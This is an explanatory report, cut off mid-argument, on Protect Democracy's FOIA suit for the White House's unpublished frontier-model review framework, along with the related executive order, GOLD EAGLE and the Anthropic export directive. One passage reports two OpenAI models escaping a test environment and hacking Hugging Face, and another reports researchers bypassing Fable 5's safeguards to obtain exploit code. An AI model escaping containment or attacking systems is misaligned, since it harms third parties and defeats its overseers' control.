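# Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models before release

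## What is this lawsuit about?

In *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, an American nonprofit is suing four federal agencies for unpublished records on artificial intelligence. The Protect Democracy Project filed the lawsuit (1:26-cv-03064) on 1 September 2026 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. It wants the text of a framework under which the Trump administration can review frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, before developers release them. It also wants the names of the "trusted partners", the organisations that the government allows to use such a model before everyone else, and any records that set out the legal basis for the arrangement. The administration calls the framework voluntary and has shared it with a group of AI companies, but has not published it.

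The suit relies on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. On 30 October the four agencies withheld in full all 30 records (60 pages) that they had found under a narrowed version of the request, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. They refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, the technology news outlet The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons when it covered the refusal on 6 November.

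Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the group as non-partisan and gives its mission as keeping American democracy from "declining into a more authoritarian form of government". The group does research, builds technology, litigates and regularly requests records from agencies. It openly distrusts the Trump administration, which it accused on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), of retaliating against AI companies that had set limits on the use of their technology. This does not affect its right to the records, because access under FOIA does not depend on a requester's politics. Groups on the right also use the statute against the same offices. For example, the conservative organisation America First Legal sued the heads of the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Management and Budget in February 2026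 (America First Legal, *Complaint*, 2026).

Two of the four defendants belong to the Executive Office of the President, the offices that directly support the president. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates national cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates national science and technology policy. The other two are the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In June, BIS issued a directive that applied those controls to AI models. Protect Democracy says the directive led within ninety minutes to a worldwide suspension of public access to two models from the developer Anthropic. ONCD is the first-named defendant and wrote the October letter for all four.

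### How the Freedom of Information Act works

Anyone may file a FOIA request, including companies and foreign nationals, and nobody has to give a reason. The requester describes the records and the agency searches for them. FOIA covers only records that already exist, so an agency does not have to answer questions or write an explanation. Protect Democracy would like to know the legal basis for the framework, but it can get that answer through a FOIA suit only if one of the four agencies has a document that contains it.

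An agency has 20 business days to decide whether to comply with a records request, with a short extension in unusual circumstances, but it can hand over the records later. A requester who shows a compelling need may ask for expedited processing, and the agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant it. Expedited requests move up the queue and must be processed "as soon as practicable", but there is no fixed date for releasing the records. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without first finishing an internal appeal.

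Agencies often miss these deadlines. Adam Marshall wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* in September 2026 that the government's backlog of requests had reached a record high in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request. Requesters ordinarily wait, but Protect Democracy went to court after 25 days.

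Protect Democracy sent near-identical requests to all four agencies on 7 August. ONCD replied 10 days later, on 17 August, that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated the reply as a denial of expedited processing and appealed the next day. It alleges that BIS and the Treasury did not respond within the 10 days. OSTP asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way, and the group resent it on 25 August.

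The 20-business-day deadline, counted from 7 August, fell on 4 September, three days after Protect Democracy sued. OSTP's 10-day deadline, counted from the second delivery, fell on the same date. So when the suit was filed, the complaint about the pace of three agencies was ripe, but the complaint about their failure to produce documents was rather early. That matters little now, because all these deadlines had passed well before the October refusal.

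FOIA has nine exemptions, the grounds on which an agency may withhold a record. They cover:

1. classified national security information;
2. internal personnel rules;
3. information that another statute protects;
4. trade secrets and confidential business information;
5. privileged communications within the government;
6. material that would invade personal privacy;
7. certain law enforcement records;
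8. reports on the supervision of banks;
9. geological data about wells.

The agencies rely on Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 in this case.

An exemption rarely lets an agency withhold a whole document. The agency must still release any "reasonably segregable" part, meaning any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so FOIA releases often contain pages of black or grey boxes. OSTP released 132 pages of this kind in September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), found almost nothing legible in them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. In October the agencies went further and said that they could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

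It is hard for a requester to argue for the release of a document they haven't seen, so courts require the agency to provide a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and names the exemption the agency relies on. The index, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*, lets the requester contest the withholding of each record individually. It sometimes also reveals details such as the records' dates and length.

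A judge who hears the dispute decides afresh whether the exemptions apply, rather than only checking whether the agency's view was reasonable. The agency must prove that they apply. The judge may read the records in private before ruling, and can order the agency to release any it has improperly withheld.

### Which White House offices FOIA covers

FOIA applies to agencies, and only some White House offices are agencies. Congress added the Executive Office of the President to FOIA's definition of an agency in 1974, but the legislators' report on the change excluded the President's immediate personal staff and any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the President. The Supreme Court adopted that reading in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). Courts therefore apply FOIA to an office if it has substantial authority of its own, but not if it only advises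 the President.

The Freedom of Information Act has long covered OSTP. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that OSTP's predecessor, the Office of Science and Technology, was an agency because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the President. In 1996 the same court held that the National Security Council was not an agency, so the Act doesn't cover it. The usual argument for exempting some offices is that a President needs candid advice, which people give less freely if anyone can request it soon afterwards. A separate statute, the Presidential Records Act, covers the papers of the President's closest staff, and the public generally can't request them until at least five years after the President leaves office.

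Neither White House defendant seems likely to defeat the suit by arguing that it is not an agency subject to FOIA. OSTP received 239 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report*. ONCD, which Congress created by statute, published proposed FOIA regulations in March 2026 and accepts requests by email and through the government's portal. The October letter also suggests that FOIA applies, since an office outside FOIA would not need exemptions. Some other bodies do dispute whether FOIA covers them. The US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, refused to produce any records in a suit by American Oversight because it says it is not an agency, according to a *Joint Status Report* in that case.

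The suit still cannot reach a memo that exists only in the files of a presidential aide. The President's closest aides work in the White House Office, a separate component, and ONCD says on its web page, *FOIA and Legal*, that it does not process requests for that office. If ONCD or the Commerce Department holds a copy of an aide's memo, Protect Democracy can usually request that copy, although an exemption may cover it. Protect Democracy therefore sued four bodies that answer FOIA requests and alleged that each holds at least one of the records.

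### What a win would change

Protect Democracy calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, and says on its case page that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". Readers could easily mistake the suit for a request that a judge stop the reviews.

The complaint claims that the agencies failed to grant expedited processing and failed to provide documents. Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to expedite processing, waive fees, prove by 15 September that they had searched adequately, and deliver all non-exempt records by 30 September, with a Vaughn index for the rest. It also asked for an order against improper withholding and for its legal costs. On the same day, it moved for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can make early in a case to prevent harm that a later ruling could not undo. *Plaintiffs'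 Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies the harm as delay in getting the records and again asks for expedited processing.

If Protect Democracy won on every point, the agencies would hand over the documents, and Protect Democracy would presumably post them, as it has posted the rest of the file. The government could still review models on the same terms, and the judge would not have decided whether any statute authorises the framework. The complaint is more careful on that question than the case page. It alleges that the government "has not specified the statutory basis", which is a weaker claim than that no basis exists.

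Protect Democracy says it wants procedural information: the framework's text, the terms of participation, who the participants are, and the criteria for granting or refusing access. It says it is not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds that determine which models the framework covers, so those would stay secret even if the lawsuit succeeded completely.

Stopping the reviews would take a different lawsuit, probably brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside unlawful agency action, or under the Constitution. The plaintiff would have to show that the framework had caused it a concrete injury. A developer whose release the government had delayed might be able to show this, as might a company that lost business because a rival became a trusted partner and it did not. Injury is much easier to show in a FOIA lawsuit, because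 the refusal of a proper request is enough.

The two kinds of case are still connected. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," Protect Democracy argues in the complaint. A company that suspects the government of treating it unfairly would struggle to plead its case without knowing the rules. Disclosure could give someone else the material for a later challenge, or it could just as well show that nobody has good grounds for one.

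### Timeline

The dates up to 1 September come from the complaint unless another source appears. All are in 2026.

- **2 June:** President Trump issues Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which calls for a voluntary review framework within 60 days.
- **12 June:** BIS sends Anthropic the directive that leads to the suspension of two models; it lifts the controls on 30 June.
- **14 July:** The White House announces GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and companies share and fix software vulnerabilities found with AI.
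- **3 August:** An unnamed White House official tells reporters that the framework is finished.
- **4 August:** AI companies go over the text in Washington, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the White House has no plans to publish it.
- **7 August:** Protect Democracy files its FOIA requests with the four agencies.
- **1 September:** Protect Democracy sues and moves for a preliminary injunction.
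- **9 September:** AI policy advocates ask the President to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
- **15 September:** The parties file a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrows its request to four categories of records.
- **30 October:** The agencies withhold all 30 records that they found under the narrowed request.
- **4 December:** The White House announces a separate agreement in which AI companies commit to minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

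## What did the June 2026 order create, and what is known of it?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, as new AI models were becoming good at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traced the government's first worries to Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of this ability. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot bind private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarised the order as an instruction to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security.

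Three of the order's provisions matter to the lawsuit. Section 3(a) sets up classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to need special handling, section 3(b) calls for the voluntary framework, and section 2(d) creates the clearinghouse that became GOLD EAGLE. The government published the full order in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so the framework's purpose is public even though its text is not.

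### What the order provides

Under section 3(a), agencies had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. The order does not list any tests, but a cyber benchmark might measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write a program that exploits it. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

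The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. The order does not name anyone else to rule on individual models, so the NSA director presumably does that too. Officials can share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

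Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design the framework together with AI developers. Under it, a developer must be able to:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure;
3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

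Under the order, developers give the government access during a 30-day period "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Reporters usually describe this as a period before public release, but it ends earlier, because the partners have the model for some time before everyone else gets it. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner.

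Early access for trusted partners lets defenders, such as a bank or an electricity company, use a model to find and repair flaws in their systems before criminals have the same tool. The order's stated aims for early access are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. It does not name any partners, but Section 2(c) may indicate who they could be. That section directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

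Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. But section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS used export-control law, not the order, against two of Anthropic's models.

Section 5 also makes the order subject to applicable law and available funding, and prevents anyone from enforcing it in court. If the government kept a developer's model for 40 days rather than the 30 the order mentions, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order. The order does not penalize developers that stay out of the framework, and it does not direct anyone to publish or classify the framework.

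Three of the four defendants in the lawsuit have a role in the order. The Treasury shares responsibility for section 3 with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. These three must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also runs OSTP. The Commerce Department takes part through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order does not mention BIS, the Commerce bureau that Protect Democracy sued.

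### How the White House finished the framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August, a Saturday. Bot Mutiny reported that the government's October list of withheld records included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated it 31 July. On Monday 3 August, a White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, obtained the same confirmation but no details of the contents.

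The official also gave Axios the administration's first public explanation for not publishing the framework, saying that documents being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official seems to have treated the framework as an unclassified document that the White House preferred not to circulate. In October, however, the government withheld it partly as classified, under Exemption 1.

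Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration comments on a draft before the deadline. The news site Semafor reported on 4 August that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had read a draft but not the final version.

Officials went over the finished version with companies that day. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, described the event as a meeting with ONCD. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reports that Google also attended. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have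 had to work largely from memory.

By the evening it was clear that the text would stay private. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been at the meeting might decline to join the voluntary scheme because they knew too little about it. Officials said at the meeting that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text.

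### What attendees told reporters

The public knows about the framework's contents only from anonymous sources and from what can be inferred from the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on its own servers, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

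This reported definition differs from the one in the order. Trump based the designation on a threshold of cyber capability, regardless of whether a model was open or closed, while Axios's sources described a test based on closed weights and national security risk. An open model could therefore exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. The sources also said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A month later, one source told Axios that officials were in effect relying on developers to recognize when they were building a frontier model.

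The exemption for open models is the best-supported detail. Axios cited multiple sources for it, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy. The two reports may share some sources, but nobody has contradicted them. Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

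One objection to exempting open models is that a review before release seems more useful for them than for equally capable closed ones. A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In the exemption's favour, the best closed American models were still ahead of the open ones when officials wrote the framework, as Dahlkamp and colleagues pointed out, and the administration worried that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated heavily. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell.

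According to Axios's sources, the models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used them and only limited access for employees. Axios did not make clear whether this meant the government's employees, the developer's or both. These details fit the order, which calls for protection against insider risk, meaning theft or misuse by people with legitimate access. They are less certain than the open-model exemption because only Axios reported them.

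Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This is reasonable because later training can change a model's abilities, and developers often add safeguards shortly before release. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably never enter the process.

Sources told Axios in September that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models, or how officials would define a covered frontier model. A White House official replied that work with industry on implementation was continuing. Mitchell reported that some attendees had complained in August that they had received little guidance, while others said this was because officials expected the framework to change with the technology. The 31 July document may therefore already differ from what officials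 and companies do.

The September sources also reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Two OpenAI models had caused such an incident in July, when they escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. A model can evidently do damage during testing, before the public knows it exists.

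The framework is separate from the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September after meeting Trump. That agreement deals with independent audits and companies' internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### One imaginary model, from designation to release

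Suppose an American developer plans to release a closed model called Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March. Under the order, the government could have access from 30 January, 30 days before the partners get it and 44 days before the public does. If the 30-day period instead ended at the public release, as press accounts imply, the government's access would start on 13 February. The table sorts what would happen at each step by how much the public can know about it.

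| Step | Stated in the order | Reported by the press | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether the framework covers Heron | Developers can ask while a model is still under development | Companies did not know in September how to approach the government | Which office answers, and how quickly |
| The government decides | Classified tests measure cyber capability against a threshold set by the NSA director | Covered models are closed, state of the art and a national security risk | The tests, the threshold and how the two definitions fit together |
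| The developer gives the government access from 30 January | Access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, under protective rules | Near-final model, secure storage, detailed logs, limited staff access | What follows if the developer declines |
| Officials review Heron | Nothing beyond the fact of access | Officials from several parts of the administration take part | What they look for, and what they can ask the developer to change |
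| Trusted partners receive Heron on 1 March | The developer and the government select them together | Sources could not say who qualifies | Names, number, criteria and length of the head start |
| The public receives Heron on 15 March | Section 3 authorises no licence or permit | No process for public reporting of incidents before release | Whether officials can delay the date in practice |

The order gives officials no power to extend the 30-day review or block a release, even if they find a serious danger on the last day. They could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse unless an agency used some other law. The framework may contain a procedure for this situation, but no source has described one.

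Some cases from before August suggest how the process might work. Semafor had heard that the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), OpenAI agreed in late June, at the government's request, to limit upcoming models to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the first report of that arrangement. Anthropic likewise restored access to Mythos 5 at first only for an undisclosed set of trusted partners.

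The names of these partners and the criteria for choosing them are still secret. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond. The choice of partners matters commercially as well as diplomatically, because a company with early access to a strong model can secure its own systems, and perhaps develop products, before its competitors.

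### What GOLD EAGLE does

The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse deals with a different problem from the framework. When many companies use AI to search the same popular software for flaws, they repeatedly find the same ones, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers working on open-source software, receive more reports than they can check. Section 2(d) of the June order therefore gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency.

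Under the order, participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary. The clearinghouse coordinates the searches so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work. It also discovers flaws, confirms they are real, decides which to repair first, and coordinates the distribution of patches, the software updates that fix them. Speed matters because an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaw.

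The administration announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities by then. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the civilian cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software providers also take part.

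Reports enter through VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An editor at the institute told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports. It would then pass them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose staff may coordinate a response.

Cybersecurity Dive identified funding, leadership and coordination as major challenges, and observed that the government had disclosed very little about how the clearinghouse would work. The White House announcement partly supports the concern about funding, since it mentions only the federal government's "existing authorities and resources". The Treasury leads the project, several security agencies support it, and a university institute handles the incoming reports, so an outsider can't easily tell who would answer for a serious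 mistake, such as a leak of unrepaired flaws.

The clearinghouse also depends on companies' willingness to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, named participation as one of the biggest challenges. Protect Democracy is asking for records that disclose AI companies' terms of participation and the programme's legal authority, and these would help to resolve some of these doubts.

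### Why GOLD EAGLE depends on CISA 2015

A company takes a legal risk when it tells the government or a competitor about a security flaw. The report may include customers' personal data or another firm's confidential information, whose owners might sue. A regulator might use the report against the company. If competitors coordinate their response, they might face antitrust claims. A cautious lawyer could well advise the company not to report the flaw.

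Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to reduce these risks. The statute lets companies share cyber threat information with the government and each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The statute defines a "cyber threat indicator" to include a security vulnerability, so it can cover the kind of report that GOLD EAGLE collects. A company that follows the statute's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, though customers may still sue over the flaw itself.

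According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, sharing information under CISA 2015 also does not waive legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice, and the public cannot obtain the shared information through FOIA. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) adds that the statute shields companies from regulatory penalties when they share threat information. The government now also relies on CISA 2015 as a ground for secrecy in the lawsuit.

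A senior administration official told The Record in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal of CISA 2015, which provides these protections. Protect Democracy cited the remark in September to argue for speed, because the statute was then due to expire on 30 September.

Congress wrote an expiry date into the statute and has repeatedly struggled to extend it. The protections first lapsed overnight on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). Congress later revived them, but they expired again on 30 January 2026. Trump signed a bill on 3 February that restored them until 30 September, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

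They did not lapse on that date because a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December. The House approved the bill on 1 September, the day Protect Democracy sued, and *Trump signs stopgap bill to avoid shutdown* (Rego, 2026) reports that Trump signed it the next day. The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, though members were voting on funding for the whole government and not on CISA 2015 alone.

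A longer renewal has wide support but has met resistance in the Senate. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, has repeatedly opposed extending the statute without changes. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 2 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. They hoped to attach the renewal to the must-pass annual defence policy bill, but the standoff had by then lasted more than a year, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

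On 23 November the statute was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A lapse would remove the statute's protection for new reports, and GOLD EAGLE needs a steady supply of those. Information that companies shared before the expiry would remain protected.

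## Is the framework really voluntary, and what law could it rest on?

Critics dispute the word "voluntary" mainly because of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June, while officials were still designing the framework.

### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The think tank CEPA says the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

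Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of them told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic says nobody told it why it should pause, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

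At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the export-control directive from BIS. The directive required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was complying, but disagreed that a narrow bypass justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

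The "ninety minutes" in Protect Democracy's account is less certain than the rest. The introduction to its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) says that the Commerce Department gave the developer ninety minutes to comply, but a later passage says only that the suspension followed within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) attributes the figure to a complaint by another company, Legion LegalTech. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately. In all of these versions, Anthropic had no time to contest the directive before obeying it.

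Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government published no detailed evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

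On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted all the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

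Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, which had seen the letter. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Approving a product before it returns to the market is close to licensing it, whatever the department's formal powers.

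### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it proposed names and the government gave feedback. The list was not public and other organisations had no way to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe.

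OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary but disliked the terms. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" but called the limits the best route to a wider release within weeks.

It is hard to tell how far the Anthropic directive influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, whose department had stopped Anthropic's models 12 days earlier. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release before that, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government might therefore have asked for some limits even without the directive.

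### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the federal government over the directive in Washington on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the directive covered them directly. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

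Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The legal standard is demanding because Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency action. A challenger generally has to show that officials clearly went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

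The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was nothing left for an emergency order to stop. No outlet seems to have reported a ruling since. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a case just by reversing itself, and must show it will not resume the conduct. Lutnick's letter would help Legion here, because in it he expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls.

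A win for Legion would limit the government's power to switch off a model, but it would not invalidate the framework. That power is the main reason to doubt that companies cooperate voluntarily.

### The case that companies consent

The argument for taking the word "voluntary" at face value has three premises:

1. The framework does not penalise a developer that stays out.
2. The companies that take part have freely agreed to do so.
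3. The government needs a statute to compel a company, but not to accept its cooperation.

The June order supports the premise that the framework is voluntary, since it contains no penalty and disclaims any licensing requirement. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, and called such oversight "government overreach". But the unpublished text could put companies that stay out at a disadvantage, such as by giving them worse access to government contracts, without contradicting the order.

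Decent evidence supports the second premise. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the June directive, so at least one developer accepted reviews before any shutdown had happened. The industry also worried that companies missing from the meeting might stay out, which suggests that companies could refuse.

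The third premise is too broad. If a company consents, the agency doesn't need the power to compel it, but it still needs authority to spend money and staff time on the reviews. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. A developer also cannot consent for anyone else. For example, officials and OpenAI might agree to let one hospital use a model early but not a rival hospital, without the rival's consent.

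### The case that the threat makes it regulation

Critics with very different politics have described the arrangement in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" in an interview with Semafor, and the liberal Center for American Progress called it a "de facto AI model licensing system". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made much the same complaint about the government's actions in June. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

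1. The government can stop a developer's model at very short notice.
2. Developers accept reviews and limits at least partly because they fear this.
3. Agreement given under such a threat is regulation.
4. The executive branch needs authority from Congress to regulate.

Anthropic complied with the directive within hours, so the events of 12 June establish the first premise in practice, even if a court later finds the directive unlawful.

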